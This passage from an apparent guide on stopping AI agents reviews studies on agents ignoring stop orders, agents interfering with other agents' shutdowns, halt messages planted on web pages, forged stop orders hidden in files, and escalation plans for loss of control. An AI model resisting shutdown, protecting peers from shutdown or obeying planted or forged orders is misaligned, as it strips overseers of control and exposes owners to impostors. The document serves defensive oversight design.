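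Even a low rate matters when there are many agents. If each of 20 sub-agents independently ignored 3.6% of stop orders, at least one would carry on in

$$1-0.964^{20} \approx 52\%$$

of stops. At 0.8% the figure would still be about 15%.

On two of the three sets of tasks, most of the models that didn't stop issued their next command without refusing, so a monitor that looks only for refusals would miss them. The wording of the order also mattered. On all three sets, models resisted least when told that the task had been cancelled. When told to stop because the budget was nearly spent, some models treated the order as a deadline, and one wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". The operators' standard order should therefore say that the task is over and leave out anything that sounds like a reason to hurry.

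Biyani and colleagues measured only whether a model accepts a stop order it has already received. They didn't test whether a model would try to prevent the order, or whether an agent that agreed to stop stayed off. The models may also have recognised that they were being tested. Two other AI models estimated the likelihood that a transcript came from a test at 0.95 or higher for the two sets built from benchmarks, and at 0.79 for the set built from real developers' sessions. Recordings of the purchasing agent's actual work would therefore make a better test than invented tasks.

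Groups of agents may be harder to stop. *Shutdown Sabotage Propensities in Multi-Agent Systems*, published by Amelie Knecht and colleagues in September 2026, tested whether an agent would interfere with another agent's shutdown. Financial Express reports that, across 17 models, agents interfered in 38.3% of runs with several agents, compared with 8.4% of control runs. Interference was more common when more agents took part and when the shutdown was harder to reverse. An explicit instruction not to interfere reduced it but didn't eliminate it. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, published in March 2026, also reported that every model in its experiments sometimes acted to protect another model.

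These tests all took place in controlled environments, so the 38.3% figure doesn't measure how often deployed agents interfere. The results do suggest that testing agents one at a time can give too favourable a result. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (2026) supports this in theory, showing mathematically that agents that would each accept correction alone can resist it as a group. A drill should therefore include all the agents that normally work together.

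### Stopping someone else's agent

A supplier whose website is attacked by an unknown firm's agent can't revoke the agent's logins elsewhere or call its builder, so it can only block the agent or change what the agent reads. Lee, Kim and Park (2026) tested the second option in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, using a benchmark called KillBench. They gave web agents harmful tasks, such as collecting people's personal details, and placed a message designed to halt the agent on the second page it visited. Each run ended in one of four ways: the agent refused before seeing the message, halted as soon as it saw it, halted partway through the task, or never halted.

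The best of four kinds of message halted an average of 47% of agents at once, excluding those that refused by themselves. The results depended heavily on the model. One combination of model and message halted 98% of agents, while the least responsive model averaged 9% across all the messages. When agents' instructions prepared them for such messages, the best kind halted only 16%.

The messages also stopped agents that were doing nothing wrong. Without a message, an agent running on GPT-5.2 completed 79% of a set of harmless tasks. It completed 22% with the message that did best overall and less than 1% with the second-best message. A shop that put such a message on every page would turn away many of its customers' purchasing agents. It could limit this by showing the message only on sensitive pages, such as account settings.

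Real halt rates would probably be lower than these, because Lee and colleagues made sure every agent that got far enough saw the message. They also ran each combination only once and didn't test stops by the model provider or the agent's owner. Such a message is a last resort for someone who has no better way to stop the agent.

### Keeping stop points out of the agents' reach

An agent that cooperates makes a stop quicker and tidier because it can finish recording an order before it stops. But the experiments give operators no reason to depend on that cooperation.

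For the purchasing agent, this means keeping the pause setting, the list of sub-agents and the logs on accounts that no agent can log in to. Only people, or simple software under their control, should be able to issue new credentials. The operators should check this during the drill by listing what each agent's login can change.

Knecht and colleagues' results also affect how a shutdown signal should travel down the chain of sub-agents. The builder's software should send the signal directly to every process, without relying on the main agent's model to pass it on. Similarly, another AI agent that monitors the purchasing agent can be allowed to start a pause but not to block or delay one. The finding about reversibility is a further, weaker argument for pausing an agent before shutting it down.

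### False stop orders

An agent that stops whenever it is told to will also stop for strangers. The agent that obeyed a man with its owner's display name had first refused him in the original chat channel, because it noticed that his account's permanent user ID was wrong. He then opened a new private channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier attempt and accepted him based on his name and tone. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's instructions, but that works only on platforms that assign permanent IDs.

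Biyani and colleagues found a similar weakness when they removed the signature check and hid forged stop orders in files that the agents had to read. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32 forged orders, and Grok 4.6 stopped for 15. Fable 5 stopped for only one, but it also ignored 23% of the genuine orders on the same set of tasks, compared with none when it could check signatures. A model that resists forged orders will tend to ignore some real ones too if it can't check who sent them.

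A digital signature can largely remove this trade-off. An authorised person signs the order with a private key, and the recipient uses the matching public key to check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the order. In *ShutdownMod*, the model decided whether to check the signature and what to do afterwards. Some models confirmed that an order was genuine and still carried on. It is safer for the builder's software to check the signature and carry out the stop itself.

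The signed order should state the agent, the kind of stop and the expiry time, and include a number that the software accepts only once. Otherwise somebody could copy a genuine order and send it again later. A signature doesn't help if an attacker steals the signing key. The Indian Express (2026) reports concerns that hackers could take over a kill switch, so the key should be kept on a separate device and the operators should be able to revoke the key quickly.

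The strictness of the checks should depend on what the order can do. A buyer who phones the builder at night without a key should still get a pause, with a call back to a known number to confirm it, because a forged pause costs about $200. A shutdown could require signatures from two people. No stop order should be able to delete files or transfer administrative rights, the most damaging parts of the impostor's attack. If the builder had allowed only a pause by that route, the impostor could have caused little more than an interruption.

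### Independent verification

Each operator has a reason to report that its own stop works. On 18 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order directing a panel of experts to consider a kill switch for advanced AI models. Financial Express reports that the order also calls for independent, ongoing verification that any such mechanism works. The order calls only for recommendations, so it doesn't yet oblige any company to build a switch or let anyone test it. Nearly two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed a bill that would have required a switch.

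The word "ongoing" is important because builders change their agents all the time, and a stop that worked in March may miss a tool added in April. It also takes many tests to establish that a stop is reliable. Suppose the operators hold a drill every month and all twelve succeed. The highest failure rate $f$ that would still produce such a perfect year 5% of the time is given by

$$(1-f)^{12}=0.05,$$

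which makes $f$ about 22%. To bring that limit down to 1%, they would need about 300 successes in a row. They can't hold 300 full drills, but software could start a harmless test agent every night, revoke its login and check that it can do nothing more. The nightly tests would cover the technical controls, and the full drills would cover the people.

For the purchasing agent, an outside verifier should choose the drill's date and trigger, since operators who know the scenario can rehearse it. The verifier should get its records directly from the mail service and the payments firm. In the sample drill, a verifier who saw only the builder's screen would have certified a stop that missed six agents. The verifier doesn't need the power to stop the live agent, and giving it a stop key would add another key that someone could steal.

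### When the stop fails

Perez argues that people should treat failures in such complex, closely connected systems as normal. A stop may come too late, halt only part of the system or meet resistance, so the operators should decide beforehand what to try next. If the builder can't confirm a halt within two minutes, the manufacturer might revoke the two logins. If activity continues after ten minutes, the payments firm could block the account's payments and the mail service could lock the mailbox. Five minutes later, the cloud host could cut off the builder's servers. The later steps do more collateral damage, so the operators should agree on who may order them.

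Backup stops help most when they have different weaknesses. If two stops each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail together 1% of the time. But if half of each one's failures come from a shared cause, such as an administrator's account that both depend on, they fail together about 5% of the time.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, considers much larger failures, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. For the costly cases, he proposes two steps. Containment cuts the system off from the infrastructure it needs, such as data centres, networks and power. Threat neutralisation then removes the danger before anyone relaxes the containment, because otherwise the original situation returns. A system working against people may have left dormant copies on other machines.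 In the smaller case of the purchasing agent, the operators would have to search for copies, unfamiliar logins and scheduled tasks before reconnecting anything.

Gruetzemacher recommends different containment for accidents and for systems that deliberately undermine human control. For accidents, such as agents reacting to one another too fast for people to intervene, he favours automatic circuit breakers that people can reset quickly. Against a system that adapts to each countermeasure, he favours deliberate escalation under proper authority. The mildest measures include closer monitoring and isolating particular machines, and more severe ones include shutting down networks or denying computing power. The most extreme is to shut down critical infrastructure such as power, accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse.

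Operators may find it hard to tell early on which kind of incident is under way, and the framework deliberately does not cover detection or verification. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI took four days to recognise its own agents. Operators who can't tell should probably contain the system as quickly as they would after an accident and restart it as cautiously as they would if it had resisted.

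Some of the clean-up, such as asking the bank to recall payments, can start while others are still trying to stop the system.

Gruetzemacher recommends preparing food supplies, medicine supply chains and backup power, partly because leaders will be more willing to authorise a drastic shutdown if people can live with the consequences. Similarly, a manufacturer with two weeks' worth of cartons in its warehouse can order its builder's servers cut off immediately, while one that is about to run out may wait too long.
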